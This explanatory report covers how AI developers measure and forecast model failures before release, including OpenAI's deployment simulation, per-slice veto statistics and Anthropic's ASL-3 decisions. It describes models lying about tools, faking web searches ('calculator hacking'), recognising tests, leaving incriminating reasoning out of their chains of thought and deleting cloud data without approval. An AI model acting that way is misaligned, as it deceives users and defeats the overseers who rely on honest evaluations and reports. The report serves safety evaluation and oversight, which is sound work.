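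In a more direct comparison by OpenAI, mental health experts graded the models' answers and found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The reductions were 39% for other mental health problems and 42% for emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the comparison does not show how often either model failed in ordinary use.

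An automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations showed a larger difference. The updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. Part of that gap may come from the choice of questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model will look worse on questions chosen because it handled them badly than on a fresh set of equal difficulty.

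Before these changes, OpenAI could have learned little about the danger from monitoring how people used the model. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In the worked example, a clean record was half as strong as evidence when the monitor caught only half of the failures. If the monitor does not look for the relevant failures, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety for this slice, however many conversations it covers.

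A higher score on the measure of success may even have been a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may simply use a chatbot more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Still, a company should not treat a rise in daily visits as evidence that its users are well.

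### An average that improves while crises get worse

Even a company that measures the right thing can be misled if it looks only at total failures. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a person in crisis. A new model cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1.05% in the other 99%, but raises it from 1% to 6% in the crisis conversations. In a million conversations, the number of failures would be as follows.

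| Conversations | Failures, old model | Failures, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 ordinary | 19,800 | 10,395 |
| 10,000 in a crisis | 100 | 600 |
| All 1,000,000 | 19,900 (1.99%) | 10,995 (1.10%) |

The overall failure rate falls by almost half while crisis failures rise sixfold. Driverless cars can likewise have good overall safety figures but repeatedly fail to stop for school buses.

The obvious correction is to give serious failures more weight. If a crisis failure counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the old model does 19,800 + 100 × 100 = 29,800 units of harm. The new one does 10,395 + 600 × 100 = 70,395 units, more than twice as much, so the company should keep the old model.

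### Whether weights are enough

A company needs a veto because people disagree about how much weight to give each kind of harm, and tests do not give exact failure rates. With the right weights and exact rates, it could do without a veto by adding up the harm from each model and choosing the one that did less.

In the example, the new model prevents 9,405 ordinary failures and adds 500 crisis failures, so the two models do equal harm if a crisis failure is about 19 times as bad as an ordinary one. A product manager who thinks the right weight is 10 would launch, and a psychiatrist who thinks it is 100 would not. No experiment can settle which weight is right. If they choose the weight after seeing the results, the person who wants to launch only needs to argue for a weight below 19, such as 15. Setting a limit on crisis failures also requires a value judgement, but a narrower one. The psychiatrist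 and the manager might agree that 1.5% is the highest crisis failure rate they would accept without agreeing on how many bad recipes equal one dangerous reply to a suicidal user.

Weights also magnify statistical noise, so the launch decision can depend on a single conversation. A test of 3,000 representative conversations would include only about 30 crises. With a true failure rate of 6%, the new model has a 16% chance of handling all 30 without a failure. The company would then estimate its total harm at 10,395 units and conclude that the update had cut harm by two-thirds. A single failure among the 30 would raise the estimate to about 43,700, and the company would conclude that the update had increased harm.

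A veto based on the upper confidence bound avoids this. If 30 test cases produce no failures, the upper bound is still 9.5%, far above a limit of 1.5%, so the result is inconclusive and the company has to test more crisis conversations. It could get similar protection by putting a confidence bound on the weighted total, but it would still need many more crisis tests.

The people who gain are also mostly not the people who lose. Thousands of users get a better answer about a recipe or a spreadsheet, and 500 others get a dangerous reply when they are suicidal. Adding the two together treats the first group's gain as compensation for the second group's loss, though the second group receives none of it. The risk is not evenly spread either. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the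 most vulnerable to constant validation. They would have good reason to object to choosing whichever model does the least harm overall, even if other users might prefer that because anyone could have a crisis some day.

Irreversible harm adds to the case for a veto. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but a rollback cannot undo a death. A user who gets a bad recipe, by contrast, can ask again. Wrongly blocking a good model is also usually reversible, because the company can release it a few weeks later, after more tests. The delay has drawbacks, which may be serious if the old model is dangerous too, but the company can see and limit them.

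### When a veto does more harm than good

A rule that sets a separate limit for each slice can reject a model that would make people safer. Suppose the new model fails in 160 of 10,000 conversations about suicide, up from 100, but cuts dangerous answers about overdoses from 400 in 20,000 to 100. It would cause 240 fewer severe failures in all, yet a 1.5% limit on the suicide slice would block it. The old model would stay in service, even though its 2% failure rate on overdoses would break a similar limit. If both models fail, the limits don't show which is better, so the company still has to compare their total harm.

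Sometimes a company can use both models. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. The company in the first example could likewise use the new model for ordinary conversations and the old one for crises. If its detector caught 90% of the crises, the failure rate across the slice would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If it caught only 80%, the rate would be 2%. Ordinary conversations sent to the old model by mistake would lose some quality, but the company could tolerate many of those errors. It would need to test the detector as carefully as the models, particularly on people who never say outright that they are in danger.

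Each added veto also makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 slices, and the results are independent, it has only a 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of passing them all. Real results are often related, because a model that handles suicide well may also handle self-harm well, and the chance would then be higher. Still, a company that added a slice after every scandal could eventually be unable to release anything. It would probably start granting exceptions, which would make its vetoes much less effective.

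It seems best for a company to veto any model that fails one of a few tests for severe and irreversible harm, and to choose among the rest by their weighted totals. If every available model fails, including the one in service, the company should use whichever does the least harm, restrict it where it can, and record the exception.

### The statistics of requiring every slice to pass

If a model must pass all 20 slices before release, the company doesn't need to make each test stricter to correct for repeated testing. It would need much stricter tests if passing any one slice were enough. With 20 independent slices, all exactly at their limits, a 5% error rate on each would give a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck.

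Suppose the true failure rate on the crisis slice is above its limit. The model then has at most a 5% chance of passing the crisis test, which it must pass to be released. Requiring it to pass the other tests too cannot raise its chance of release above 5%. The same holds whichever slice is over its limit, even if the test results are not independent.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The model is unsafe if it exceeds the limit on *any* slice (the union), and the company approves it only if it passes *every* test (the intersection). Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, developed the method for products that have to meet several standards at once, such as a sofa fabric that must be both strong and hard to set alight. Berger distinguished the consumer's risk, of accepting a bad product, from the producer's risk, of rejecting a good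 one. Testing each property separately and requiring all of them to pass holds the consumer's risk at exactly the chosen level and, according to the paper, makes the producer's risk as small as possible.

Drug regulators reason in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers trials with several measures of success. The draft put trials in which a drug must show a benefit on every main measure under the heading for cases that need no statistical adjustment. For example, a drug for Alzheimer's disease might have to improve both memory and everyday functioning, and each result would face the usual standard of evidence.

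The company needs a 5% test on each slice because it does not know how many slices are bad. A model exactly at its limit on two independent slices then has only a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of passing both, far below the 5% the company was willing to accept. Loosening each test to a 22% error rate would raise that chance to about 5%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. But a model that was bad on one slice and excellent on the other would then have about a 22% chance of release.

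This protection covers only the slices the company tests, and it also holds back some good models. The company can hold back fewer of them without making the rule less safe.

### Fewer slices, larger samples and fixed margins

Suppose the limit on each slice is a 1% failure rate, and the model's true rate is 0.1% on all of them. The company can use the single-slice bound from the worked example to require a small sample with no failures or allow a few failures in a larger one. In each row below, a model at the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last two columns assume the results are independent.

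| Tests per slice | Failures allowed | Good model passes one slice | Passes all of 3 slices | Passes all of 20 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 41% | 0.3% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 77% | 18% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 92% | 59% |
| 913 | 4 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

A company with 20 slices and 299 tests per slice would reject almost every good model. Roughly tripling the sample to 913 tests per slice, or 18,260 in total, nearly solves the problem. With three slices, 628 tests per slice, or 1,884 in total, give a good model a 92% chance of passing. The company has to choose its row of the table before testing to avoid repeated looks at the results.

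It should also name the slices in advance. Once the results are in, someone who wants to stop a launch can nearly always find a small group on which the model did badly by chance. Someone who wants to go ahead can hide a bad slice by merging it into a larger one. For example, if the 10,000 crisis conversations became part of a "sensitive topics" slice of 100,000, and the model failed in 1% of the other 90,000, its failure rate on the merged slice would be 1.5%, which could be within the limit.

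The definition of failure needs the same care. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A company could decide beforehand to count a reply as a severe failure if two of three clinicians say it is. For a slice where a missed failure could lead to a death, it might count a reply if even one clinician does.

Some companies will want to compare a new model with the old one instead of setting a fixed limit. If they require the new model's measured failure rate to be no higher than the old one's, a model that is exactly as good will be rejected about half the time, however many tests they run. They can avoid this by allowing a margin, such as half a percentage point. If both models fail in 1% of crisis conversations, about 4,900 tests of each would give an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within that margin. With a margin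 of one point, about 1,200 tests of each would be enough.

A company short of test cases will therefore be tempted to widen the margin. In the example, a half-point margin allows up to 50 more crisis failures in a million conversations, and the company should decide whether it can accept that number before it considers the cost of testing. Ten updates, each half a point worse than the last, would raise the failure rate from 1% to 6% without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling on the failure rate, used alongside the margin, would prevent this.

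None of these measures helps with a slice that nobody has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gave an early example, a program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The program scored 0.94 on those patients but only 0.77 on those without a drain, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. The standard labels did not separate out the untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis, so the difference appeared only when a radiologist checked the images for drains.

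OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in April 2025, since they noticed a fault that no existing category covered. Unease like theirs is a good reason to hold a launch while someone writes a test, but it is too vague to be a permanent veto, because a few cautious testers could then block every update. For GPT-4o, the test could have been a few hundred conversations in which a user proposed a bad idea or described a delusion, with reviewers counting how often the old and new versions each agreed with the user.

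## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because nobody had written a test for it. Even a test that covers the right fault rarely shows how often the fault will occur in ordinary use. Deployment simulation addresses both problems by running an unreleased model on conversations people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI and compared their forecasts with what the models did after release. Their published forecast errors also give a developer some basis for choosing a safety margin, which the company in the worked example would have had to guess.

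### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for train times, gets an answer, and then asks what four tickets would cost. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers take this conversation from the records of GPT-5.2, delete everything after the second question, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They do the same with a large random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details.

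An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a particular failure. They then freeze the instructions. The predicted failure rate is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

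This comparison cannot reveal the grader's own mistakes. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could exactly match the rate measured after release, but both figures would be half the true rate. OpenAI's graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to recognise some kinds of deception. Reading it may become less useful, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

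The method also simulates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies. This makes it harder to catch a new model that would gradually encourage a delusion over an hour. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### How good the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception.

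OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, though not made entirely before release.

Most of the 60 forecasts for the three later models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, given in failures per 100,000 replies, show the range.

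| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best result is probably in the first row, where it correctly predicted that a common form of deception would triple. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the real rate was 21 times the predicted one.

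Developers often just want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts taken from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 comparable cases where a failure's real rate rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties in which neither model produced any extremist content. Developers also cannot know before release which rates will change this much, and across all 27 comparable cases the simulation's advantage was much smaller, with 20 correct forecasts against 16.

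The simulation did not beat a simple forecast that every failure rate would stay the same. The preregistered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that later occurred. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 types of failure but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), mainly because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It came closer than the simple forecast to the real rate for 8 of the 11 types whose rates rose by at least half or fell by at least a third. Predicting such changes is more useful for a release decision than predicting that a rate will stay the same. But a company that relied on the simulation alone would have wrongly expected fabricated facts to fall by half.

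The audit for new kinds of failure has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running one then. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit detects any failure that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, that result rules out new failures more common than about 3 in 100,000.

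### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because people's conversations change. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release. First they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' questions again in the simulation and compared the failure rate with that of its original replies. Any difference had to come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations were the same. Then they compared GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on these conversations with its simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's users, which isolated the effect of using older conversations.

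The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the simulation halved a failure rate and the older conversations raised it by half, the forecast would be three-quarters of the true rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Changes in conversations also matter. For many failures, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so the researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

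### What a 21-fold error does to a ceiling

Suppose a company had set a ceiling of 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The forecast of 1.7 was well below that, but the released model's rate would have been three and a half times the ceiling. If the company had instead limited the total to 100 cases a week, it would have allowed 5.9 million replies a week based on the forecast, and those would have produced about 2,100 cases. At the real rate, it could have allowed only 284,000 replies. Calculator hacking is mostly a nuisance, but a forecasting error of the same size could be fatal if it involved harmful replies to suicidal users.

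A company can allow for forecasts that are too low by dividing the ceiling by a safety margin and requiring the forecast to be below the result. Past errors suggest how large the margin should be. For GPT-5.4, doubling every forecast would have made it at least as high as the real rate for 15 of the 20 failures. Multiplying by 3.6 would have done so for 19, and including all 20 would have required a factor of 21.

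If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 20 past errors, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being worse than all of them. A margin with 95% confidence therefore has to be as large as the worst past error, a factor of 21. Using the second-worst, a factor of 3.6, gives about 90% confidence. With a margin of 21, a ceiling of 10 in 100,000 would require a forecast below 1 in 210,000. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company could not show that any model met this requirement.

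The company could reasonably use a smaller margin for disallowed content, which depends less on tools. Williams and colleagues published forecasts of nine such failures for each of the three releases, 27 in all. The largest underestimate was by a factor of four, for help with violent crime from GPT-5.2. Unsafe help with self-harm from the same model was underestimated by nearly as much, with a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 and a real rate of 5.0. By the same reasoning, a margin of four would give about 96% confidence. The company would have to define these groups before the next forecast, just as it names its critical slices before testing.

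Both margins are probably less certain than this, because the 27 forecasts cover only three releases, and forecasts for the same release share causes of error. They therefore provide much less evidence than 27 unrelated forecasts would.

A margin also applies only to the simulation that produced the errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company had changed its simulation too much since GPT-5.5 to check that model's forecasts fairly. Such changes may well be improvements, but each one leaves less evidence to justify a smaller margin. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old simulation alongside the new one for one more release.

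A developer can measure part of the error before release by replaying the current model's own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and chance could not explain some of the error for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also began comparing simulations of two models. It simulated GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of traffic and predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. Distortions that affect both models equally cancel out in this comparison, so OpenAI could check a ceiling by multiplying the old model's real failure rate by the predicted change. The result would still include any distortion that affects only the new model.

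### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to label each as real or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" made many tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

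A safety bound could be far too low if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the worked example, 3,000 tests without a failure gave an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 99% of those tests and behaved well only for that reason, the remaining 30 would give a bound of 9.5%, and the permitted exposure would fall from 1.3 million conversations a week to about 14,000. If it recognised every test, the results would provide no bound.

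This is the worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. Even if 26.8% of tests were worthless as evidence, 3,000 tests would count as about 2,200, and the bound would rise only to 0.14%. But a model may notice a test without writing it down, so the developer cannot tell where between 0.14% and 9.5% the bound should be.

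There is some evidence that the problem is real and growing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In one training run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the measured rate of such awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. OpenAI points out that a test could also exaggerate the danger, if a model is careless because it wrongly believes nothing in its environment is real.

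Deployment simulation largely avoids this difficulty because the questions come from real people. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. If suspicion is equally common in the simulation and in use, the forecast needs no correction for it. However, a commenter on the forum version of the paper wrote that models often suspect a test when a tool returns an error, and Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The conversations in which a model suspects a test may therefore include many of those that matter most, and a simulation in which tools fail too rarely would miss them.

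### Failures too rare for the sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a company would need to simulate about 30 million conversations. A company that sees no failures in one million conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in this case.

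Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention weapons, and the failure rate within that group is 1 in 100,000. A million conversations from that group would contain about ten failures, and the company would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all traffic. This works only if the company knows which kinds of conversation are likely to contain failures. It also fails for dangers that come with a new ability, since nobody asked the old model to do what it could not do.

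The same approach could supply the 225,000 realistic conversations with at-risk users that the chatbot company in the worked example needed but could not write. Such conversations make up 0.15% of traffic, so the company would have to search 150 million conversations to find them, which is feasible only for a very large service. Even then, the sample might be skewed, because OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats and users who had not allowed it to use their data, and people in a crisis may be more likely than others to want privacy.

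A developer therefore still needs tests that deliberately provoke catastrophic failures, and it needs to keep looking for failures after release. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

### Simulating tools as well as conversations

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

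OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second model. When the agent tries to open a file or contact a server, the second model writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown one real and one simulated ending and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

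A simulation method that is realistic for one model may be less realistic for the next. When OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated ending won 42% of the time. The simulation still predicted that Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company found increases of similar size. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

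### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

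That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but the rarer errors are large. In a wider comparison, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor would therefore need a margin of up to 11-fold to cover most past errors. Errors were about 37 times as large for failures linked to tools and long tasks as for other failures. WildChat contains little of that kind of use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

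Auditors also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' study, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for some failures, such as replies that hid the model's uncertainty, for which the error roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison. Such replies are hard to detect without knowing how uncertain the model was.

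WildChat may be most useful for comparing companies, because everyone can use the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models also scored by Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, the two sets of results ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

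### Nubank's screening before customer exposure

A company without millions of suitable past conversations can simulate the customers too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank does this for a support agent that handles card deliveries and replacements. A language model plays the customer and reacts to each of the agent's replies, so the simulation can cover a whole conversation. The simulation also uses invented responses in place of the bank's systems.

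Nubank uses the simulation to decide which versions of its agent real customers may use. Before testing a change, the team writes down what the change should improve and what result would count as a pass. It then runs the current agent and the new one under the same simulated conditions. If the new version passes, it becomes eligible for a live A/B test. Otherwise, the team revises it.

The invented customers are only roughly realistic. In one comparison, 14.9% of them wrote at least 200 words, against 0.1% of real customers. Across four versions of the agent, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation with real failure scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

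Roughly realistic simulations may be enough for screening, where the team only needs to know which version is better. Nubank tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one it chose failed a check of how it retrieved information 35.2% of the time, versus 2.4% for the existing agent. Engineers reduced these failures before any customer used the new agent. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

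These results concern the quality of service more than severe harm. Alcobaça and colleagues report live results only for agents the team had chosen through simulation, so nobody knows how many good candidates the team rejected. The simulation also uses invented versions of the bank's systems, so it doesn't test the real systems' delays and side effects. An agent that ordered a second card whenever a server was slow to confirm the first could pass every simulation, so the live test still has to start with few customers.

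## Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers can replay old conversations to learn how often a new model will lie about its tools, but not to learn whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. They test for such abilities directly, and the results are often inconclusive. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each had to decide what to do with a model that nobody had shown to be either dangerous or safe.

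### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-2, the baseline, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached that threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

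Most of the tests were meant to rule a danger out. If a model did badly enough on them, Anthropic could conclude that it lacked the dangerous ability. A few harder tests could show that a model had crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule the danger out, but its results did not prove that it had crossed the threshold. The company released the model to the public with ASL-3 protections and said that it did not know whether the model needed them.

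Anthropic's system card for the model (the safety report published with a release) describes one of the tests, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided each assisted group's average score by the internet-only group's to get an "uplift" ratio.

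| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Under Anthropic's limits, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 would have passed if Anthropic had treated the averages as exact. Anthropic instead judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out ASL-3, although every participant's plan contained critical failures.

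That judgement was right, because the ratio is much less certain than "2.53" suggests. Both averages come from a handful of people, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies the error. A ratio r is compatible with the results at roughly 95% confidence if

|63 − 25r| ≤ 2 × √(s² + r²s²)

where s is the standard error of each average, meaning how far it would typically stray from the true value in a trial of this size. The system card's account of the trial does not define its "±", and the answer depends heavily on what it means. The table assumes nine people in each group.

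| If "± 13%" is | s | Range for the uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of individual scores (one standard deviation) | 4.3 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| A 95% margin of error on each average | 6.5 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| The standard error of each average | 13 | 1.0 upwards, with no upper limit |

The lower limit of 2.8 falls inside all three ranges, so the trial was inconclusive whichever range is used. Even for the most favourable range, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, with the same average scores, to bring the whole range below 2.8.

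The trial could not have reached the upper limit, an uplift ratio of 5, however dangerous the model was. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a group with perfect scores would have reached a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A company that uses a ratio should check before the trial which scores would cross its limits.

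Other tests gave similar but inconclusive evidence. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores under 50% as ruling the danger out and scores over 80% as evidence for it, with more evaluation needed in between. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

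Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released at the same time under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone. Its uplift of 1.70 was well under 2.8, but by the formula above, the top of its range is 2.6 on the most favourable reading of "±" and 3.6 on the next most favourable. Anthropic also relied on the specialists, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. ASL-2 may well have been the right choice, but Anthropic made it by weighing the evidence as a whole rather than requiring each test to rule out the danger.

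### Why precaution was affordable

ASL-3 did not restrict who could buy Claude Opus 4. Its main addition was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of answers about such weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders for reporting ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit, giving the company time to notice.

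Anthropic had the protections ready because it started on them early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. A company without working classifiers would have had to either delay the launch or argue that a result of 2.53 was acceptable.

Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. It gave no figure for this, and better evidence was slow to arrive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, and a test of eight people doing simple tasks could not show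 much. The larger laboratory study of 153 people described earlier found no significant benefit from models of mid-2025. By then Anthropic was preparing stronger models, and the result did little to justify weaker protections for those. In April 2026 the company still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed this threshold, and it kept the classifiers.

### Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model by judgement

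On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, with little human help, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many into working attacks. It solved every problem in one standard set of security challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours.

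These results left little doubt that the model was capable, but they were much weaker evidence of how much damage it would do if released to the public. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed two tests, one on simulated industrial equipment and one that required breaking out of a properly configured, up-to-date secure environment. Nobody could determine in advance how many criminals would use the model, or whether defenders would repair the flaws it found before attackers exploited them.

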